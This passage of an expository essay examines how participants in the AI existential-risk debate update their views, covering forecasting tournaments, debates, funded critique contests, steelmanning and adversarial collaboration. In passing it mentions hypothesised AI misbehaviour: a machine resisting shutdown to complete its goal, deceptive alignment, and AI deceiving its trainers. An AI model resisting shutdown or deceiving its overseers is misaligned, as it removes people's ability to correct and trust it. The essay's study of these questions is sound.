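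Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair, learning whether alignment researchers halve their estimates would widen the disagreement by about 10%. The researchers probably won't halve them, and if they don't, the concerned participant will become more worried while the sceptic's view stays the same.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for this pattern is that people take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. This is sensible for one person but works badly if everyone does it, because a superforecaster who waits for the median superforecaster to move helps keep the median where it is. The mistrust between the groups also resembles O'Connor and Weatherall's model, in which scientists discount reports from colleagues whose beliefs differ from theirs. The participants here discounted people's opinions, which is easier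 to defend than discounting their data. But a community that learns about risk mainly by watching its own members will be slow to notice anything they have missed.

### Arguments against events

Another reader of the institute's summary concluded, more harshly, that the failure to persuade the superforecasters was strong evidence that the case for catastrophe is weak, because they had been right more often than most people and had little to lose by raising their estimates. The same reader argued that safety researchers have a motive to believe the case, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

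How much weight this deserves depends partly on how well superforecasters predict AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

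| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. A reasonable combined ratio is perhaps three or four to one in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but it would count much the same evidence four times, because all four results came from one general advance in AI. The combined ratio supports the experts' views on AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence for their views on catastrophe.

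Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risk. The superforecasters' good record elsewhere and the experts' better guesses about AI tests are therefore both weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

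Events have since changed people's views on a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10, with electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups more than halved without an organised debate between them.

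About 74% of the 264 people stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% went down by more than a point. The panel measured expected impact rather than danger, and in the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The survey can't separate the effect of what people saw AI do in those nine months from the effect of what they read about it.

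In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already made most of the progress that either group expected by the end of the year.

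This bears on one part of the sceptics' case, though it doesn't show that AI will be catastrophic. In 2023 they already gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They doubted that the dangerous stage would follow so soon. One said that their view would be substantially different if the question had covered the next few centuries. Anyone who relied on slow progress should now be less sure, but progress has little bearing on the sceptics' other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

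The concerned group is also accountable for its predictions. One member said they would lower their estimate of the risk to about 25% if humanity got through a year of 15% economic growth, because very capable AI would then exist without having killed everyone. Others took such growth as a sign of greater danger. Participants disagreed about this even within each group, so a community that cites rapid progress as proof of its view should show that it said beforehand what rapid progress would mean.

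### Audiences

Debates before an audience reach many more people than an eight-week project. Three attempts to measure their effect all have serious weaknesses.

The first is a set of four online polls that AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes as "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read an argument for worrying about it and estimated again. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the largest poll, which omitted the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

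The pollsters think the counterarguments caused the difference, which fits O'Keefe's finding that objections without replies reduce a message's effect. But they changed the list between polls instead of randomly assigning different lists within the same poll, so something else may have differed too. The answers were also noisy. People changed their answers more when they used a slider than when they used buttons, perhaps because they could not return the slider to the same spot. A dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music, was rated third most compelling but ranked third from last at raising estimates. When a general audience hears either camp's arguments, some of the change in their answers will probably have little to do with the arguments' content.

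The Harvard event of March 2026 had a more attentive audience. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered Kestin for about 35 minutes. Of the 35 people whose probability band changed, 29 moved up. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Confidence rose for 31 people and fell for 7, with the largest average increase among newcomers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

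Kestin and Soares report that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they see as further evidence that people were really updating their beliefs. The added confidence could equally be a sign of a persuasive speaker. Tormala and Petty's students became surer because of a few words of introduction, so a rise in confidence is weak evidence that anyone had good reason for it. The speaker was also a co-author of the study, there was no control group, and half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Kestin and Soares calculate that the shift in estimates is 3,734 times more probable under their best-fitting explanation than if people had been equally likely to move either way. That rules out chance, but not politeness towards the speaker or the possibility that the most impressed listeners were the most likely to stay and answer.

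In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, while the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing toward LeCun and Mitchell, which made them the winners.

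A swing that small could occur even if both teams argued equally well. If each team had won over 9% of its opponents, the side that started with 67% would have dropped to 64%, because it had more supporters to lose. One audience member also reported that the page for the final vote would not load, so the second vote may have come from a smaller and different set of people. The result shows little more than that two hours of argument did not greatly change the audience's overall opinion.

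### Unfamiliarity or entrenchment

People worried about AI risk often say that sceptics have not understood the arguments. Field's survey of 111 AI experts seems to support them. The 21% figure in its abstract counts the experts who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, not everyone who had heard of it. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the other experts.

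Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a −0.23 correlation with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Of those who knew the concept, 29% still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. The survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded it. People who join such a programme are usually worried already and learn the vocabulary as a result.

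Teaching should change minds if ignorance is the main cause of disagreement. Field gave each expert one of four short readings: three warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and changed about as much after the news article as after the warnings. A few minutes of reading teaches little, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had 80 hours of it and could then recite most of the other side's case, so ignorance can't explain much of their disagreement. It may explain more among newcomers, whose opinions changed most at Harvard, but that result doesn't show whether they had learned something or had only heard one side put well.

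These findings don't show that the people who kept their views were entrenched. No group in these studies showed clear signs of backfire, and a person can fully understand an argument and still have good reason to give it little weight. The 2023 participants disagreed about whether long theoretical arguments deserve trust and about how fast the world changes, and reasonable people start with different views on both. However, the collaboration did not report how certain participants felt, and nobody knows how much the arguments should have changed their minds. The findings would be the same if one group had been right to keep its views or if both had been stubborn.

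The forecasts that participants made in 2023 could help to settle this. Each participant recorded what they would believe if METR found the dangerous abilities, if alignment researchers halved their estimates, or if any of some thirty other things happened by 2030. McDiarmid's psychologists were fairly good at predicting how they would respond to replications. If the institute returns to the same 22 people once the outcomes are known, it can compare what they believe with what they said they would. A sceptic who predicted moving from 0.1% to 1% but stays at 0.1%, or a concerned participant who predicted falling to 6% but stays at 25%, will need to name something else they learned that justifies it.

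## Published steelmen and critiques in the AI risk debate

The participants in the 2023 collaboration had to say in advance how they would react to various future events. People who write essays and books about AI risk, or who pay others to criticise their views, rarely do this. To judge how far a published critique tested someone's view, a reader would want to know who chose the critic or the objections, whether people who hold the opposing view accepted the summary of it, whether the author said beforehand what would change their mind, and whether anyone's credence, plans or spending changed afterwards. In most well-known cases, only some of this information is public.

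### Paying for criticism

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities on several questions about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved those probabilities past stated thresholds. Funders seldom make such specific commitments. FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed before it could judge the entries, so nobody knows whether it would have revised its probabilities when the arguments warranted it.

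Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the 2023 collaboration, ran a smaller successor contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, announced $225,000 in prizes for essays on either of two questions. The first was how likely people were to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as humans can, by 2043. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy staff, whose answers before the contest ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of an essay's marks, and clarifying the concepts for 33%.

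*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners chosen from 135 entries. All six gave reasons to think AGI less dangerous or further away, and one was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work.

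When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft answered that the entries had not moved the judges "a ton", and that sceptical winners were unsurprising in a contest for the best challenges to the foundation's outlook. But the judges' estimates ran from 5% to 50%, and could have been too high or too low. Marius Hobbhahn's essay, which explained why AGI might come sooner than a well-known forecast implied, won nothing, although both groups in the 2022 tournament turned out to have underestimated AI's progress on tests.

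"A ton" is also hard to interpret. A judge whose estimate fell from 20% to 15% might not describe the change that way, yet it would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to justify it, which is strong evidence for an essay to provide. Open Philanthropy had published the judges' range of estimates before the contest and could easily have published an updated range afterwards. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the rules described, and nobody answered in that discussion.

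The philosopher David Thorstad had predicted this sort of outcome when the contest opened. He expected the contest to be "primarily confirmatory" and more likely to reinforce the group's views than to shift them. He wanted outside experts to do most of the judging, as they do for ordinary scientific prizes. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that the staff might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different style of thinking. But the aim was to change the staff's thinking, and Schukraft thought outsiders would find it hard to represent the staff's point of view.

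Both had a point, because only the judges could know whether an essay had changed their minds, but they were poorly placed to notice when a good essay should have changed them and didn't. The small shift is consistent with Thorstad's prediction, but it could also mean that the entries were weak, or that the judges had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. There is no evidence that the contest made anyone more confident.

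### Objections chosen by the people who answer them

In October 2022 Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, published an essay on gaps in the basic argument for catastrophe. She suggested, for example, that advanced AI systems might not pursue goals very single-mindedly, or that their goals might be close enough to ours. Unlike the twelve researchers behind "The Best Case Against Us", she left the objections unanswered. She also described what the world might look like if each gap mattered, so readers can compare her descriptions with events. Other safety researchers replied separately. It is unknown how much the exchange changed anyone's credence.

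AI Impacts later published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, each with a few counterarguments. One reader found the counterarguments consistently bad and suspected that the compilers had not talked to good critics. The reader thought it pointless to print objections that nobody would stand by, such as the suggestion that AI might not soon make catastrophic weapons feasible. The reader thought Kestin had raised a better objection with Soares at Harvard, that language models pick up human goals from human writing, but admitted that the strength of such objections was hard to judge from inside a community devoted to promoting the arguments for risk. For most of the arguments, the list names people who have spoken favourably of them. AI Impacts could have met much of the complaint by also naming a few people who hold each counterargument and asking them to check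 its wording.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a large online supplement. Each chapter has a page that answers common questions and objections the book had no room for, according to their *Resources for Introduction*. The book's website credits the communications team at their own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with assembling the supplement. Readers can submit further questions. It is unknown whether optimists would recognise their own views in the objections, or whether a submitted question has ever changed an answer.

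The labels for the objections also vary. *Resources for Chapter 11* uses the neutral phrase "proposed reasons for optimism". *Resources for Chapter 5* introduces its objections as "hopes and copes", and a cope, in internet slang, is something people tell themselves for comfort. Readers therefore see an objection called wishful thinking before they read it, much as in Begby's account of evidential preemption. The supplement is still useful because readers with a particular doubt can find the authors' reply and judge it. But it would be misleading to cite the number of answered objections as a sign of how well the book's argument has survived criticism.

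Yudkowsky described the danger in a 2007 essay, *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, long before writing the book. The essay recalls his childhood in Modern Orthodox Judaism, where questioning was respectable within limits. A rabbi might raise the conflict between the seven days of creation and the age of the universe, because he had a clever way to resolve it. Nobody dwelt on the killing of Egypt's firstborn children, though the community read the story every year. Yudkowsky writes, "You only attack targets you know you can defend." He thinks people do this by instinct, because rehearsing a familiar defence feels good and thinking about a real weakness hurts.

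He advises looking for the most damaging objection, then asking what an intelligent opponent would say to one's first reply and to one's second. A page of common questions is unlikely to do this, because the most common questions may not be the most damaging and such pages usually stop after the first reply. Opponents would have to supply the answers to those replies themselves.

### Optimists on the case for catastrophe

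The best-known writers in the optimistic camp have mostly attacked the case for catastrophe and seldom set out the best case against their own view. In 2019, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued on Facebook about whether a machine with an ordinary goal would resist being switched off. Russell said that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that designers would build safeguards into the machine's goals. Neither needed a steelman, because each could correct the other directly, but neither said what evidence would change his mind.

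Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control, partly because developers can inspect and adjust an AI system's workings in ways that nobody can with a human brain. In one of the winning entries in Open Philanthropy's contest, Pope also argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Some people support this idea by pointing to human evolution, since human abilities grew very quickly after a long period of slow change. Pope replied that this happened because humans became able to pass on large amounts of knowledge between generations, and that AI training has no similar barrier left to overcome. He then considered two other ways AI abilities might jump, and argued that people could manage both.

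In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, a reader called Max H objected that Pope had attacked a strawman. Max H said the argument concerns systems at or above human level, which can reflect on their situation and deceive people, so facts about today's weaker systems don't answer it. Pope replied that his scenarios did involve AI at or above human level. Soares came up with the sharp left turn, so even one line from him on whether Pope had described it correctly would have been more useful than this exchange.

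The writer Zvi Mowshowitz used prediction markets to help decide which of the winning essays to answer. People bet on whether he would later consider reviewing each one a good use of his time, and he read and answered Pope's essay because of the result. This took part of the choice away from him, which is rare among people who answer critics. Mowshowitz also complained that nobody knew which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected, so he expected most of the effort behind the contest to be wasted.

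In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) observe that the AI safety community has no standard statement of its argument, so they criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one. Using a text that their opponents wrote makes it harder to misrepresent them. The three complain that the book does not provide the evidence its title promises. They also have a stake in the question, since they wrote the essay partly to answer people who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

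A reviewer for Lawfare reached a milder version of the same verdict, judging that the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page that accompanies a video about the book, links to the essay by Barnett and colleagues and to critiques by Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill. Readers can therefore find critiques alongside the argument, which readers of the vitamin E and ego-depletion papers usually could not.

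In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say that scepticism about existential risk from AI has appeared widely in the media but has had little rigorous scholarly treatment. They reconstruct and assess three sceptical arguments: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They name Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among the critics of the existential risk view. It is unknown whether any of these critics has accepted the reconstructions.

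According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Because the argument concerns priorities, someone could accept it and still think extinction fairly likely, and refuting it gives nobody a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. The pseudonymous writer zchuang, on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), thought the argument's popularity had caught fellow members off guard. If so, many of them would have left it out of a steelman without noticing.

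### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because organisations, laws and habits limit how fast people can adopt it. Two weeks earlier a group at the nonprofit AI Futures Project had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Readers soon treated the two as opposing views.

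AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander helped write, answers six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that superintelligence is close to meaningless. It quotes long passages from the original before responding to them, which is more than most critiques do to represent their targets accurately.

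Even so, in a guide to their essay later published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us" and that he names the wrong cruxes. For instance, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human ability depends on tools and training more than on biology, so he was attacking an assumption they had explicitly rejected.

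Alexander has the better case on another point. The AI Futures Project thinks its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say this isn't a crux for them, because the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the technology and a better design would not remove them. Yet they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A development that would make them doubt their whole thesis is a crux. By Yudkowsky's test, the concession also belongs in the main text.

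The two sides even disagree about how much AI is used today. To show that AI is spreading fast, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this sounds right to a doctor on its team. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. A survey would probably settle most of this disagreement if both sides first agreed on what counts as use. Without such a survey, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

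Narayanan and Kapoor's guide is consistent about what should not change people's minds. When some readers warmed to their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025, the two told them this was a mistake. Their thesis concerns how slowly people adopt AI, so the strength of a new model isn't evidence for or against it. This respects the rule about expected evidence, but it also leaves critics with fewer ways to test the thesis. Their prediction about forecasting and a similar one about persuasion partly address that worry. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures what AI agents can do, into a warning system for abilities that could transform parts of the economy. They say their claims about slow adoption will face a much harder test once AI has those abilities.

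### A summary that both sides signed

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had organised the discussions, drafted a statement of their shared views, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented them. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

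The statement lists 11 points of agreement, including that alignment remains unsolved, that nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid improvement inside a company would be dangerous. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. The statement has no equally plain test for the "AI 2027" team, who think strong AGI is more likely than not within the decade. Its absence in 2035 would count against them, but they do not say how much.

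If both groups give the same probability to everything that happens before 2029, those events have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two views, so neither group can cite them as support. This also limits the complaint about unfalsifiable stories, because uneventful years before then would confirm neither the theory that AI will destroy us nor the theory that it won't. In Asterisk, which published the statement, the authors say they are working together on measurements that would show earlier which future is coming.

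| Case | Who chose the objections? | Did opponents accept the summary? | Did anyone say in advance what would change their mind? | Documented change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund contest | Entrants | Opponents could write their own case | Yes, thresholds of probability | None, since the fund closed |
| Open Philanthropy contest | Entrants, with staff as judges | Opponents could write their own case | Judges gave credences but no thresholds | Not "a ton", with no figures |
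| Grace's essay | Grace | Unknown | Partly, by describing how each gap might show itself | Unknown |
| Supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book | MIRI staff, with questions from readers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pope's contest essay | Pope | Disputed by a reader | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Futures Project's reply | AI Futures Project | No | It gives dated forecasts | Later dates, credited to other causes |
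| Joint statement | Both sides | Yes | Yes, for Narayanan and Kapoor | Plans for shared measurements |

The joint statement is the only case in the table where people on both sides are known to have approved a description of their own position. They reached it through conversation, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a point-by-point reply to Alexander because they expected to talk past him in turn. But they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year and offered to hold more. They say people can ask stupid questions in private and edit the conversation before publishing it.

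### The dispute over steelmanning

Several of these exchanges went wrong because a critic misdescribed a view, and people in the AI safety community disagree about whether steelmanning makes such mistakes more or less likely. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, thinks it often makes them more likely (*ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, 2022). He argues that someone who replaces an opponent's argument with a better one is no longer addressing the factual question of what the opponent believes, and that both people then find it harder to notice the original mistake. He would keep steelmanning for brainstorming. In arguments, he would have people try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests and look for cruxes.

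Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, who finds other people's attempts to strengthen his arguments unsatisfying because they "rarely resemble my actual views", and Yudkowsky, who warns that an attempted steelman usually comes out weaker than what the other person would have said. For example, a worried researcher might try to strengthen "AI as Normal Technology" by adding that AI systems will soon stop improving, which would make slow change easier to believe. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that their conclusion holds even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so a new breakthrough would refute the added claim without refuting their view. A sceptic makes the same mistake by replacing Soares's argument about uncontrollable machines with a more familiar one about terrorists misusing AI.

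*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* replies that people usually argue to learn about the world, not about each other. Repairing a faulty criticism can reveal a real weakness that rebutting the faulty version would miss. Programmers do this routinely when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. Requiring critics to pass an ideological Turing test first would also drive away people who have noticed a real error but don't know the rest of the view. The essay accepts that some would-be steelmanners produce something worse than the original, and recommends the test to them as an occasional remedy.

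A commenter on that essay explained why people may not notice when they need the remedy. Suppose a writer holds a view for five reasons but leaves out one because it seems too obvious and two because they are too subtle for a short post. A reader who improves the remaining two may end up with a much weaker case than the writer's full one and have no way of telling.

Steelmanning works better when the other person is there to correct it. In a comment under Bensinger's essay on LessWrong, one writer described arguing about free will with a religious friend for more than an hour, only to learn that the friend had agreed with the main point all along and objected only to the wording. The writer thought they would have saved most of the hour if the friend had tried to restate the point early on. Bensinger's objection is much weaker when a steelman is a guess that the other person can reject. A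 published steelman gets no such correction unless its author seeks it.

Another comment there applies the practice to AI. The commenter argued that sceptics have less reason than believers to read the arguments for AI risk, so they may express insights in ways that experts find easy to dismiss, and that these insights are worth restating more strongly. The commenter also wondered whether it would be better to pay reasonable sceptics to study the arguments in depth. The 2023 collaboration did roughly that, and the sceptics learned the arguments but did not accept them.

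Separating the uses of steelmanning resolves most of the disagreement about it. Anyone trying to find the truth should improve every argument they meet, whatever its source, but a public claim to have answered one's opponents requires evidence that they hold the view in question. One commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* liked calling a steelman "fanfiction of your idea" because the phrase doesn't suggest that the person improving the argument understands it better than its owner. "The Best Case Against Us" would be a more honest essay if it were written with that understanding.

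### Who changed their minds

"AI 2027" provides the clearest recent record of a change in views. Each co-author had published a median date for strong AGI, the date by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, and gave a new one in the joint statement seven months later.

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

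All three moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's views but remained very far from them. They attributed the change to events since April and improvements to their forecasting model, and did not say whether critics had prompted any of the improvements. A later date also need not mean less danger. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors were calling for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. That date is part of a policy proposal and is weak evidence of when they would otherwise expect superintelligence to arrive.

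Kokotajlo has also admitted an older error, in a 2021 essay predicting what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay's technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. The concession supports their claim that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects. He made it to an opponent, but it concerned a failed prediction that anyone could check.

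Narayanan and Kapoor report changing their minds on one point. They had attributed the common feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a bias that makes any current change seem bigger than past ones. They now think they were wrong to dismiss it. People got used to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and forces them to keep deciding whether to use it. They still believe their central claim that adoption itself is slow.

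Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known converts to the worried camp, changed their minds in 2023 and credited what the new language models could do. Neither named an opponent's published essay as the cause. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration likewise credited the public reaction to GPT-4, not anything a sceptic had told them. These accounts may understate the influence of essays, because people forget where they first met an idea, and an argument they read years ago may be the reason a later event struck them as important. People also find it easier to say publicly that events have changed than that an opponent was right.

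### Critiques that clarify without persuading

A critique can be valuable even if it changes nobody's credence. Under Open Philanthropy's rules, an essay could succeed by identifying a crux that showed what research to do next. The judges also praised the clear arguments in some entries whose conclusions they rejected.

Suppose a funder puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. After reading an essay about whether AI systems will learn to deceive the people training them, the funder realises how much the estimate depends on the answer. The funder would raise the estimate to 35% if deception proved common and lower it to 5% if it proved rare. The funder thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so the estimate stays at 20%. But the funder now knows which experiment to pay for and has made a prediction that others can hold them to.

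One of the contest's two first-prize essays shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone within a few decades, they would see less point in saving, which would push interest rates up. Since rates were not high, either investors were badly wrong or neither outcome was near. Several readers replied that everyone already knew investors had not thought about AGI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thought it valuable to test even an obvious claim by working out precise predictions. But he doubted that expectations of AGI would raise interest rates, since some investors might save more to profit from it. He said the essay had shifted his view less than the fact that investors rarely talked about explosive growth.

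In his comment, Barnett says what the essay contributed, which step he doubted and how little it changed his mind. The judges could have done the same for each winner in a few sentences. Without such an account, anyone who has read a critique and kept all their views can say "it clarified our thinking", including people who should have changed them a great deal. The joint statement is more convincing on this point because its readers can see what became clearer. The two groups differ over whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory or needs years of contact with the real world, and over whether control without alignment will still work once AI is much more capable than people.

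Communities also need to be candid with critics about how open they are to changing their minds. zchuang thinks effective altruists often open a discussion by saying that they are ready to change their minds, then thank the critic warmly without answering the criticism. The critic feels misled when nothing changes, and never learns which parts of the argument were weak. zchuang would rather people argued back forcefully and thanked the critic afterwards. One reply was that criticising a community is tiring, and that moving straight to disagreement can discourage useful criticism later.

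## The record of adversarial collaboration and outside review

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" were both published before the two groups wrote their joint statement. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents start working together earlier, before anyone knows how the experiment will turn out. Psychologists have used the method for about 25 years, so there is some record of what it changes.

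### How opponents run a study together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which hardly anyone admits a mistake. In 2001 he, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published an alternative and a trial of it. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that many people who read about Linda, an outspoken young woman, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed that people stop making this error when they are asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Mellers arbitrated between him and Kahneman. Their procedure, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

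1. A researcher who wants to attack a rival's work proposes a joint study instead, with an arbiter whom both sides accept.
2. The opponents design a test together. Each names results that would change their mind at least a little, and says how they would interpret results they don't expect.
3. The arbiter records these statements and keeps control of the data.
4. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will probably not settle the matter, and each side may propose another after seeing the results.
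5. They agree in advance to publish the outcome together.

The fourth step reflects Kahneman's observation that people who get a result they dislike quickly think of explanations that had not occurred to them when they approved the design. Writing predictions down doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see which explanations came late. By Lakatos's standard, a late explanation is still respectable if its author uses the second study to test it.

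Kahneman and Hertwig drew separate conclusions from the trial's experiments. In a 2022 lecture, Kahneman said that opponents in his adversarial collaborations had hardly ever changed their minds, though he still preferred the method to angry replies.

One later project went better. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that people's daily happiness stops rising once they earn about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Mellers again as arbiter, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 working Americans. In 2023 they reported that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, but levels off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth. The questions in the older survey distinguished unhappy people from the rest, but not happy people from very happy ones. Each man had been right about part of the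 population, which probably made it easier to agree.

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock now run a project at the University of Pennsylvania that organises such studies. They argue that opponents stop each other from choosing whichever method is most likely to favour their own side. (The 2023 collaboration on AI risk borrowed the name but ran no experiment.)

### Two theories of consciousness

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a much larger test in *Nature*, comparing two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain.

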